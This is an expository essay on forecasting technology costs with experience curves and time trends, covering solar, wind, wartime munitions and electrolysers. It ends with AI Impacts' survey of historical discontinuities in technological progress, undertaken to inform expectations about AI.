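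If $X_i$ is the change in log cumulative production in year $i$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shocks, the variance of the forecast error before allowing for autocorrelation is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right).$$

When production grows at a constant rate, this reduces to the formula for the random walk, so the two laws should forecast equally well. The formula also shows what happens if a government speeds up production. For a ten-year forecast based on five past changes, the expression in brackets is $10 + 20 = 30$ if growth stays steady. If production grows twice as fast as before, the second term quadruples and the total is 90. The expected fall in cost doubles, but the standard deviation of the forecast rises by about 70%, because any error in the learning rate applies to twice as many doublings.

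Lafond and colleagues again forecast up to 20 years ahead from six years of data at a time, and they used the true future production in the Wright's law forecasts. Even so, these forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Their advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. When a forecast from one law was far off, the other law's forecast was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount. Alberth's earlier test, in 2008, had found experience curves far superior, but he measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years.

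The errors were consistent with the model once Lafond and colleagues allowed for an autocorrelation of 0.19, the average across the technologies after removing nine extreme values. Some of their other methods gave about 0.4, and the estimate changed with the length of the data window, which they took as a sign that the model doesn't describe the process perfectly.

They also had to estimate how much of each product people had made before the data began. They assumed that production had always grown at its average rate in the data, which can imply an enormous earlier total for a slow-growing product. Milk ends up with an exponent of −2.59, so each doubling of cumulative production would cut its cost by 83%. But cumulative milk production grows by only about 0.7% a year, so the next doubling would take about a century. The exponent is useless for predicting what would happen if farmers suddenly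 produced much more milk, but it does no harm to a forecast that assumes production will keep growing slowly.

The model gives a learning rate of 23% for solar modules. Multiplying the exponent in Wright's law by the average growth of cumulative production gives a predicted change of −0.1209 a year in the logarithm of price. Moore's law predicts −0.1213, so the two forecasts are practically identical when plotted against time. But the Wright's law forecast assumes that cumulative production will keep growing by about 37% a year, and most projections published at the time showed a slowdown.

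Later work has used the same approach. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* brings together a decade of research on such time-series models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

### What "predictable" means

Farmer and Lafond's central claim is that they know how wrong their forecasts are likely to be. This is compatible with sudden changes in trend, and they say their data contain several clear examples. Their model has no term for such changes, but the hindcasts made shortly before each change were wrong, and Farmer and Lafond included those errors when they set $\theta$. This may be one reason they needed a value of 0.63 when the individual series suggested 0.25. If so, the wider error bands would be partly an allowance for changes in trend.

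Two of their other results suggest that large breaks were uncommon. Forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to at least 16 yearly changes. If trends had often broken, forecasts based only on recent data would have worked better. They also found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning extreme yearly shocks that are more frequent than a normal distribution would predict.

The allowance for breaks reflects only the breaks that happened to products in this sample, which excludes technologies that had failed to improve. Other technologies affect a forecast only through $\theta$, since the drift and $K$ come from the product's own history. The solar band is wide partly because module prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s. A product whose costs have stayed close to their trend gets a narrow band, even if it is about to face its first raw material shortage.

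Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to underestimate costs. This suggests that long-range forecasts of this kind tend to be optimistic, although few series are long enough to test this.

### Old solar forecasts and what happened

The median ten-year forecast for modules in 2023 was 30 cents a watt in 2013 money. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical 2023 cost of $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents a watt, in 2020 money. That is about 23 cents in 2013 money, since American prices rose by roughly 12% between 2013 and 2020. Modules were therefore about a quarter cheaper than forecast, well within one standard deviation. Assuming that the price would stay at its 2013 level would have given a figure 3.5 times too high.

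This is a good result for the central forecast but a weak test of the error band, whose upper limit is 18 times its lower one. Prices could have stayed the same or fallen by 90% and still been inside it. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the method's forecasts of renewable costs have typically stayed within their 95% ranges. With ranges this wide and only a few closely related technologies, the forecasts would probably have done so even if the ranges were somewhat too wide or too narrow.

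Nagy and colleagues' forecast is harder to check because it concerns electricity from residential solar systems. Using Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009, they expected a cost, excluding storage, of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). The ranges show the expected size of the error and are narrower than 95% limits. In the underlying model, about half of outcomes should fall outside them.

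Baumgärtner and Farmer's figures describe solar farms, which produce cheaper electricity than rooftop panels. Nagy and colleagues put the cost from industrial-scale systems at about two-thirds of the residential cost. Applying that ratio to their forecast for 2020 gives 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. The average cost across countries in 2022 was 9.7 cents in 2020 money, above that range, but this average gives a small, expensive market the same weight as China. Putting the average investment, finance and output figures for 2022 into the formula for levelized cost gives 7.4 cents, just inside the range.

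Allowing for inflation since the forecast would narrow the gap a little, but the central forecast would still be too low, probably by a factor of around two. An error of that size after 11 years is fairly ordinary by the standards of the 2013 study. One explanation is that the cost of electricity depends partly on things solar manufacturers can't improve, such as the amount of sunshine and the return investors demand, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022.

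In 2023, everything in a solar farm apart from the modules cost between $300 and $900 per kilowatt, up to three and a half times the cost of the modules. Someone who forecasts module prices correctly can therefore still be badly wrong about the price of solar power.

The alternatives to simple trends were often worse. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that integrated assessment models, the large models of the economy and climate that governments use to plan for climate change, used to substantially overestimate the future costs of renewables. Farmer and Lafond give an example of the opposite mistake, in which forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nobody can adjust a simple trend to suit their hopes for a technology.

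### Why wind may reach a floor

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast each cost component separately. They expect solar electricity to cost about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2050 and wind about 4.3 cents. Wind is higher because the costs of a wind farm other than the turbine, such as installation and permits, have on average not fallen in almost three decades.

An example shows why this implies a cost floor. Suppose a wind farm costs $1,500 per kilowatt, including $900 for the turbine. Each year, financing and maintenance cost 12% of the total, and each kilowatt of capacity generates 2,100 kilowatt-hours. If turbines became free, the remaining $600 would still cost $72 a year, or 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate the floor at about 3.5 cents.

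The total cost approaches the floor gradually. If the turbine in the example gets 4% cheaper each year, the total falls by 2.4% in the first year. After 28 years, the turbine costs about $290 and the total falls by only 1.3% a year, even though the turbine's cost is still falling by 4%.

Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that wind turbines became cheaper largely by becoming bigger, which also made them harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so builders could standardise the work and learn from repetition. If this is right, the 3.5-cent floor results from how engineers have chosen to improve turbines, not from a physical limit, and a new way of installing them could lower it.

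If solar and wind kept expanding at their recent rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Allowing for this slowdown raises the Wright's law forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 from 0.8 cents to between 1.2 and 1.5 cents, but doesn't change the Moore's law forecast.

Baumgärtner and Farmer tested the wind result by leaving out the most recent years and forecasting them, and the forecasts agreed with the data within statistical error. But they say two short global series are too little to validate the global part of their model, so for that part they rely on the earlier tests across many technologies. Those tests support extending a trend with a wide error band, but they give much less support to the claim that a cost that has been flat for 30 years will stay flat for another 25.

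## Separating the effect of production from the effect of time

Moore's and Wright's laws forecast about equally well because cumulative production, in most industries, grows almost as steadily as the calendar. Sahal worked out the algebra in 1979. Suppose that unit cost falls exponentially at rate $m$ while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$:

$$y_t = y_0e^{-mt}, \qquad x_t = x_0e^{gt}.$$

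Solving the equation for production gives $t = \ln(x_t/x_0)/g$. Putting this into the equation for cost gives

$$y_t = y_0\left(\frac{x_t}{x_0}\right)^{-m/g},$$

which is Wright's law with an exponent of $m/g$. Production has no influence on cost anywhere in this derivation.

With $m = 0.10$ and $g = 0.30$, the exponent is one third. Cumulative production doubles every 2.3 years, and in that time the cost falls to about 79% of what it was, so the learning rate is about 21%, which is ordinary. The plot of cost against cumulative production would be a straight line even if the whole fall came from cheaper raw materials and the factory's workers had learned nothing.

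Nagy and colleagues checked the identity on their 62 datasets. They fitted Wright's law to each product, separately measured how fast its cost fell and its cumulative production grew, and plotted the Wright exponent against the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of production growth. The points cluster tightly along the line where the exponent equals this ratio, though this is a judgement from the plot and not a measured correlation. The exponential curves fitted some series very well and others poorly. A poor fit to cost does little harm to the identity, because the logarithm of cumulative production is nearly the same axis as time, stretched by a factor of $g$, so erratic costs are just as erratic on either axis.

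The identity also explains the strange exponent for American milk. The cost of milk fell about 2% a year while cumulative production grew 0.7% a year. The ratio of these rates is nearly 3, close to the fitted exponent of 2.59.

Cumulative production is smooth because it is a sum. A bad year for sales can halve annual production, but it only slows the growth of the running total. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) shows that if production follows a random walk, the total grows in the long run at the same rate as annual production and fluctuates less. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) approximate the standard deviation of the total's growth as the standard deviation of production growth multiplied by $\sqrt{\tanh(r/2)}$, where $r$ is the average growth rate of production. For $r = 0.30$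 the multiplier is 0.39, so yearly swings of 20 percentage points in production growth shrink to about 8 in the total's growth.

### Nordhaus's objection

If both time and production lower costs, the yearly fall in log cost is $h + bg$, where $h$ is the progress that would happen anyway, $b$ is the true effect of experience, and $g$ is the growth rate of cumulative production. As long as $g$ is constant, we can estimate only the sum from the data. Someone who fits Wright's law alone attributes the whole fall to production.

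Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, added a complication: lower prices also increase sales. His model has two equations, with $p$ for the rate at which the price falls and $g$ for the rate at which output grows:

$$p = h + bg, \qquad g = \varepsilon p + z.$$

The elasticity $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and $z$ is the growth in demand that would occur at a constant price because population and incomes rise. The slope that a researcher would measure on a plot of price against cumulative output is the ratio of the two growth rates, and solving the equations gives

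$$\beta = \frac{p}{g} = \frac{h + bz}{\varepsilon h + z}.$$

This equals $b$ if there is no outside progress. Otherwise the error is

$$\beta - b = \frac{h(1-\varepsilon b)}{\varepsilon h + z}.$$

In a shorter version of the argument, Nordhaus (2011) took as typical a price elasticity of demand of 1, demand growth of 4% a year from causes other than price, and technical progress of 1% a year from causes other than experience. If experience has no effect, the price falls by 1% a year and output grows by 5%, so the measured exponent is 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13% when the true rate is zero. If the true exponent is 0.25, the measured one is 0.4, and a true learning rate of 16% is measured as 24%. A government that paid for five doublings of production, relying on the 24% figure, would expect costs to fall by 75%, but the extra production would lower them by only 58%.

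The bias is upward whenever $h$ is positive and $\varepsilon b$ is less than one. (The 2011 text prints this last inequality the wrong way round.) If the true exponent is 0.25, the second condition fails only if buyers respond to a 1% price cut by buying over 4% more. The model would then have no steady growth path, since each price cut would cause a larger one. The bias can also be downward. If raw materials are getting more expensive, $h$ may be negative and the plot will understate the learning.

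"Outside progress" is a slightly misleading name for $h$, because Nordhaus includes in it every source of falling cost except experience, including economies of scale and the returns to research, whoever does it. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) makes the related point that, in energy models, a curve based on production alone attributes gains from research spending to building more units. Adding research spending as a separate cause may help, but only if spending and production have grown at different rates.

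Nordhaus also applied the calculation to real data. For American business from 1948 to 2007, he got an exponent of 0.28 for productivity against cumulative output. When he added a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.15, which would mean that productivity more than quadruples with every doubling of cumulative output, while the passage of time lowers it by about 7% a year. He then estimated exponents for 34 industries. Only four fell between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible, and the estimates with and without a time trend had a correlation of 0.009.

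The algebra is hard to dispute. Thompson reached a similar conclusion in 2012, finding by simulation that a regression will show an effect of experience even if cost depends only on time, provided that buyers respond to price. The replies address how much the problem matters and how to get round it, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer review several of them. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues worked out conditions under which cumulative production can stand in for the real causes without distorting a climate model's results. Söderholm and Sundqvist had already tried replacing production with variables that affect it but do not respond to cost. They also found that when they included research spending, adding a time trend no longer changed the estimated effect of experience very much.

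Another reply is that Nordhaus's unstable estimates reflect a weakness in his data. When two causes rise together, a regression that includes both gives unbiased but very imprecise estimates, because the data contain little information to separate their effects. Levitt and colleagues saw this in a car factory, where time and experience had effects of opposite sign in weekly data but not in a larger set of daily data. On this view, the remedy is to find a case where production did not grow exponentially.

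### American munitions in the Second World War

American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and later in the war orders levelled off and fell. The armed forces bought what the fighting required. Price was one of the criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three that the War Production Board set in March 1942: speed of delivery, keeping the best factories free for the hardest jobs, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. So falling costs did not cause the rise in sales. This makes the war a natural experiment, an event that changes one possible cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

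Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of the labour hours needed per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, five are for ships and 23 come from the Ford Motor Company's archives and cover products such as jeeps, armoured cars and tank engines. The second has one early and one late unit cost for each of 523 military products of nearly every kind. Some of these costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has monthly price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

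Their main equation uses changes instead of levels:

$$\Delta \log y = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \log x.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected change in cost in a month when experience does not grow, and $\beta$ is the extra change for each unit of growth in the logarithm of experience. A new production line might double its cumulative output in a month, while a mature one might add 2%. If cost falls much faster in the months of doubling, $\beta$ accounts for the fall, and if it falls at the same pace in both kinds of month, $\alpha$ does. The correlation between experience and time ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. That is still high, but Lafond and colleagues compare it with Lieberman's figures for the chemical industry, which were all above 0.9.

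The table converts their exponents into learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Monthly fall due to time | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Allowing for time lowers the learning rate in every row, the direction Nordhaus predicted. For unit costs and contract prices, it removes over 40% of the apparent effect, but not all of it. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally; the abstract of the published article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), uses the phrase "roughly similar proportions".

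The evidence for an equal split is much weaker than the evidence that experience mattered. In the labour data, fitting cost levels instead of monthly changes cuts the time trend to 0.4% a month, which would be only about 6% of the total fall. Using the previous month's experience instead of the current month's raises the share to about 55%. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the War Department has its own time trend, but with only seven branches, the margin of error is wide enough to include the original estimate.

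Not knowing how much was produced earlier adds to the uncertainty. American factories had made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and made about 300,000 during it, so Lafond and colleagues assumed in their product-level data that every model began with experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, with 680 built, this meant assuming prior experience of 136 aircraft. Under assumptions about prior experience that they consider plausible, the share due to time could be as high as 70%.

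Comparing individual products gives some support to their reply to Nordhaus. Across 118 plants and products, the exponents estimated with and without a time trend had a correlation of 0.37, compared with Nordhaus's 0.009. The correlation falls to 0.16 after correcting for earlier production, so the war reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The design can show that something which grew with production lowered costs, but not that it was practice. Factories installed a great deal of machinery during the war, and machinery reduces labour hours whether or not anyone learns. When Thompson collected better figures on equipment for the Liberty cargo ships, he found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated the effect of learning. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research spending on each product. General technical progress seems unlikely to explain all of the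 time trend, because a fall of 2.2% a month is about 23% a year. Some of the fall probably came from equipment, training and better-organised supply, all of which the war brought about.

Two features of wartime production also limit how far these results apply to other products. Many contractors could expect the government to reimburse their costs, so they had less reason than usual to reduce them, although an efficient firm could hope for more orders. And the factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. The design of solar modules changed between 1980 and 2013, so their experience curve includes the effect of redesign, which the wartime curves largely leave out.

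### What happened when production fell

Ford's M-20 armoured car is the clearest example in the wartime data. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped steeply by the following spring. It recovered somewhat but never returned to its peak. The labour needed for each car fell more or less throughout, and followed a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes.

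The continued fall in M-20 hours after output peaked counts against the idea that cost depends on the current scale of production, because hours should have risen as output shrank if it did. In their pooled results, Lafond and colleagues also found that monthly output had a negligible effect in all three datasets once they allowed for time and experience. The M-20 is weaker evidence for Wright's law over Moore's. Cumulative production was still rising and time was still passing, so both laws predict that hours would keep falling after the peak.

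At Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle, by contrast, productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled down production, and Mishina rejected cumulative production as a source of the savings. Lafond and colleagues say that this finding doesn't generalise to their data. They also tested whether factories lose experience over time, using a model in which each month's stock of experience is the previous month's stock multiplied by a retention factor, plus the month's output. The factor that best fitted the labour data was 0.91, which would leave only 32% of the original stock after a year without production. With this factor, the share of the fall due to time rose from 33% to 46%. The model fitted hardly better than one without such losses, so the data don't establish whether they occur. If the factor is right, though, experience shrinks whenever a month's output is less than 9% of the accumulated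 stock, and slow production alone would be enough to raise costs.

This evidence covers production that slowed but did not stop. A factory that makes nothing has no labour hours per unit to record, so the wartime series can't show how a stoppage affects cost while it lasts. Lafond and colleagues also did not estimate separate effects for the months when production was falling.

### Splitting a technology into components

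Counting experience with a whole technology may be a mistake, because a solar farm or a hydrogen plant combines factory-made equipment with site work, and different people get better at each.

*The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines this for water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. It divides the cost of a plant into the stack, where the water is split, the supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks, and the engineering and construction. Most of the cost is outside the stack. The two main types of stack are alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). Alkaline stacks use fairly cheap materials such as nickel, while PEM stacks need platinum, iridium and a precise coating process that has no use in an alkaline factory.

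A forecaster has to decide whether building one type of electrolyser makes the other cheaper. Suppose the world has 8 gigawatts of alkaline capacity and 2 of PEM, and then builds 30 more gigawatts, all alkaline. With a learning rate of 20% and a shared curve, both types become 36% cheaper, because total capacity has doubled twice. With separate curves, alkaline stacks become 39% cheaper and the cost of PEM stacks doesn't change. The choice between shared and separate curves therefore matters mainly when forecasting the cost of the type that people aren't building. The same question arises between regions, since Chinese alkaline stacks are already much cheaper than Western ones, and trade barriers could keep the knowledge behind them from spreading.

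Atouife and Jenkins assume learning rates of 15, 20 and 25% and compare the results. They do not measure any, and could hardly do so yet, because only 20 of the 520 gigawatts of projects announced by 2024 had reached a final investment decision. Their work shows how much forecasts depend on the assumed structure. Splitting the cost into components doesn't show whether production causes the fall in cost, because each component's cumulative production can grow just as smoothly as the total.

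Wind power comes closer to a test. Every wind farm needs both turbines and installation, so experience with the two has grown together over the same years, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found that only the turbines have become cheaper. Neither the passage of time nor accumulated experience is therefore enough to make a cost fall. In solar power, module and site costs fell equally fast. This fits badly with the expectation Atouife and Jenkins take from other solar research, that site costs fall more slowly with experience than module costs.

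Baumgärtner and Farmer also suggest that countries learn from one another. Their evidence is that when a country's non-module solar costs differ from the world average, the gap tends to shrink by about 15% a year on a logarithmic scale. But wind costs other than turbines converge at least as fast, so convergence can happen without any learning that lowers costs overall. Some of the convergence may just reflect a bad estimate in one year followed by a better one in the next.

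Other research suggests that cumulative production is only a proxy for other causes of progress. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that costs followed experience most closely for chemicals whose manufacturer had run specific projects to improve the process. Funk and Magee documented substantial progress in technologies before their first sale, which Wright's law cannot explain because commercial production was still zero.

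### Steady growth and what comes after it

The table uses the same product as before, whose cost falls at 10% a year while its cumulative production grows at 30%. It shows how fast the cost would fall if cumulative production grew at a different rate, under three explanations that fit the past equally well. The rates are exponential, as in Sahal's derivation.

| Growth of cumulative production | Time alone | Half time, half production | Production alone |
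|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

The laws make the same prediction in the row for 30% and different predictions in every other row. In the last row, one predicts continued progress and the other predicts none. They also differ if annual output levels off instead of stopping. Within five years, growth in cumulative production drops from 30% to 12% a year, and under Wright's law costs fall by 4% a year instead of 10%. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few examples of production that did not grow exponentially to tell the laws apart.

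## How AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps, and how many it found

The forecasting studies measured how far costs usually stray from their trends. A single jump in a technology's history barely changes such an average, so researchers have to look for jumps directly. AI Impacts did so to learn whether AI might leap to human-level ability instead of approaching it gradually. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that if advanced AI arrived through a large jump, it would be more likely to come sooner than predicted, surprise people and shift power suddenly. Extending current trends would then be a poor way to predict its arrival, and researchers would do better to study how to prepare for it or get some warning.

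AI Impacts planned to find out how often other technologies had jumped, use that frequency as a starting estimate for AI, and then adjust it for evidence about AI itself. It also wanted to know what tends to come before a jump, for example whether a trend that has jumped once is more likely to jump again.

### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

Grace (2015), one of the project's main authors, reported at the start of that year that the search had found a couple of very large jumps, a couple of smaller ones and a long list of claims still to check. In August the project began offering the public $50 to $500 for each good example. AI Impacts (2015) preferred changes of more than 20 times the normal yearly progress, completed in under a year, in a measure that covers a broad category of things. The project knew of only two good examples at the time, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors,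 which carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than physicists had thought possible. The offer closed in November 2016.

Other suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. The full list had about ninety suggestions. Some named a technology, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and others a trend, such as the height of buildings. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes the process as of December 2019, says that around fifty suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished. The completed work consists of 21 case studies covering 38 trends. The case study on the height of structures covers four of these trends, and the one on particle accelerators covers three.

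The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases. They favoured measures that looked likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They avoided measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and close variants of measures they already knew had jumped.

### Turning a jump into years

The researchers first had to choose a metric, and most technologies can be measured in several ways. A better cotton gin might raise the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, lower the cost of cleaning it, or reduce injuries. The choice depended heavily on what data they could find. They used existing datasets or searched for figures themselves, concentrating on the years just before a suspected jump. When a source was vague, they recorded the best performance they were sure of. If a 1909 record was somewhere between 10 and 12, they entered 10,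 and if an advance came at an unknown date between 2010 and 2015, they entered it under 2015.

Next they defined a past rate of progress for each data point, using only the points before it. They nearly always treated the trend as either linear, growing by a constant amount each year, or exponential, growing by a constant percentage. In unclear cases they leaned towards exponential. The past rate is the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the stretch they chose, not the slope of a fitted line. They did not adopt a faster rate after a single leap, but usually did after two in a row.

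They then compared each new point with what the old rate would have produced. For a linear trend growing by $r$ units a year, the size of the discontinuity in years is

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0),$$

where $y_0$ is the previous value, $y_1$ is the new one, and $t_0$ and $t_1$ are their dates. In AI Impacts' own example, a metric that has been growing by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Put another way, the old trend would have reached 610 by then and would have needed another 95 years to get to 800.

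For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms:

$$D = \frac{\ln(y_1/y_0)}{g} - (t_1 - t_0),$$

where $g$ is the average yearly growth of the logarithm. Nuclear weapons are a real case. The metric is relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to do the work of one unit of weight of the explosive. In AI Impacts' data it rose from 0.5 around the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, so $g$ is $\ln(3.7)/1142$, or about 0.00115, and effectiveness doubled roughly every 600 years. By 1945 early nuclear weapons had reached about 4,500. That is an increase of 2,400 times, or just over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the old rate. It took three.

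AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years ahead of the earlier trend and large if it is at least 100 years ahead. This measure depends on the speed of the earlier trend as well as the size of the leap. The Washington Monument, finished in 1884, was only about 6% taller than the record Lincoln Cathedral set in 1311, yet it counts as a large discontinuity of 106 years. Record heights had grown by an average of 1.4 centimetres a year over the previous eleven thousand years, and at that rate the extra nine metres would have taken longer than the 573 years between the two records. A faster trend needs a much bigger leap. If a metric doubles every year, a development has to multiply it by more than a thousand to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

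Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a technology that jumps back to its old trend after a pause doesn't register as a discontinuity, however sudden the jump. For example, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in a day scores zero.

In the last step, a researcher decided whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and counted only those that did as robust. A point can be far ahead of the best-guess trend simply because the data are too sparse or erratic to support a good guess. Columbus's second voyage, for example, counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but there were hardly any earlier crossings to compare it with. There is no formula for deciding this, and Katja Grace describes the verdicts as her own judgement in AI Impacts' summary of the results.

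### The results

The four rows below overlap, since a discontinuity can be both large and robust.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| Robust, of either size | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| Both large and robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

Judging whether each discontinuity is robust removes more than three-quarters of them, so this step affects the result more than any other. Of the 39 large discontinuities, 14 pass. Ten events caused those 14, and AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the events with the trends they broke.

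| Event | Year | Trends broken | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Structure height (three measures) | About 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship tonnage and ship displacement | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
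| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic for passengers and for weapons | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Relative effectiveness of explosives | About 6,800 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed across the Atlantic for weapons | About 500 |
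| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The 12 trends that these events broke are not independent evidence. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, once for each measure of height, although the three measures are identical until long after it was built. Eight of the 12 trends concern structures, ships or Atlantic crossings. Counting case studies instead of trends avoids most of this duplication, and 9 of the 21 case studies (43%) contain a large robust jump. This share is higher than the share of trends because the smooth case studies also contain related trends.

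Averaged across trends, 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, but these accounted for 14% of progress. In the 12 trends that had at least one, they accounted for 38%. AI Impacts also gives a frequency of about one large robust jump per trend every thousand years, which is the average of the trends' individual rates. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a rate of only about one every 5,000 years, because a few series begin thousands of years ago with almost no data. Neither rate is much use for judging a technology that is a few decades old.

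Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had risen by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls the overall pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a one-off gain.

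The ten events happened in very different circumstances. Nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The *Great Eastern*, a ship several times heavier than any before it, seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea, and it never filled its holds. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, may have been feasible for years before anyone wanted one, since it was inaccurate and fired small shells.

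Aircraft could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range to cross it. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but only for hundreds of feet. Aircraft gained speed and range over the next 16 years. The first one able to cross nonstop was about four times as fast as the best liner, so all those years of improvement appeared in the record at once.

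### Why the totals have changed

The investigation went from two good examples in 2015 to ten large robust events in 2020. An earlier version of its main summary listed 68 discontinuities, 37 of them large, and the current version lists 88, 39 of them large. Part of the growth came from better suggestions. The researchers also found many jumps in places where they were not particularly looking for them, which persuaded Grace that the early difficulty of finding examples had been weak evidence that jumps are rare. Calculating a score for every data point also turned up many discontinuities that nobody would notice on a graph, though most of those are not robust.

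Some reported totals differ because they count events rather than discontinuities. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events. Ten of those events caused a large robust discontinuity, five caused only moderate robust ones, and 48 caused no robust ones. The summary that reports "ten events" and "53 events" is therefore consistent with the one that reports 88 discontinuities, since ten and 53 add up to 63. "Robust" has also been used in two senses. AI Impacts describes five of the eight jumps in bridge span as robust to slight changes in the fitted trend, but only the George Washington Bridge counts as a clear departure from an established trend.

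AI Impacts gives the number of trends as both 37 and 38 in the same article, but twelve is about 32% of either. Grace says she has corrected so many errors that more must remain, but that she would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the robust events.

### Which measures jumped and which did not

AI Impacts sorted its metrics in two ways. It separated those about usable products from those about basic physical quantities, whole industries or society. It also distinguished between features, which are desirable but not the technology's main purpose, performance at that purpose, and overall value, which takes cost into account. For example, the size of a ship is a product feature, and the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day is a measure of product performance. The counts below include discontinuities that are not robust.

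| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Trends with at least one | Large discontinuities | Trends with at least one large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 13 | 32 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Product features make up 42% of the trends and 83% of the discontinuities. This may be because a builder who wants the longest bridge or the biggest ship can get it by spending more or giving up something else, whereas improving what customers care about most requires progress in many areas. But a few series with many jumps also affect the totals. Two measures of Royal Navy warship size supply 17 of the 73 discontinuities, and the number of books produced in Western Europe supplies all five in the bottom row. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because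 people may notice and suggest sudden changes in size more readily than sudden changes in usefulness.

Three of the 38 trends measured overall value, and none of the three had a discontinuity. They include the real price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and the data for both are poor. This category is closest to the unit costs in the Performance Curve Database, but three trends are too few to test whether costs usually fall smoothly.

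Several trends showed no discontinuity of even ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) derived three measures from a chart used in a Cornell University physics course: the energy of the particles, the energy available when they collide, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle approaches the speed of light. Each measure followed a single exponential trend without a jump. This counts against the idea that basic physics is especially prone to leaps, although the ten-year test allows fairly large steps when a trend is steep.

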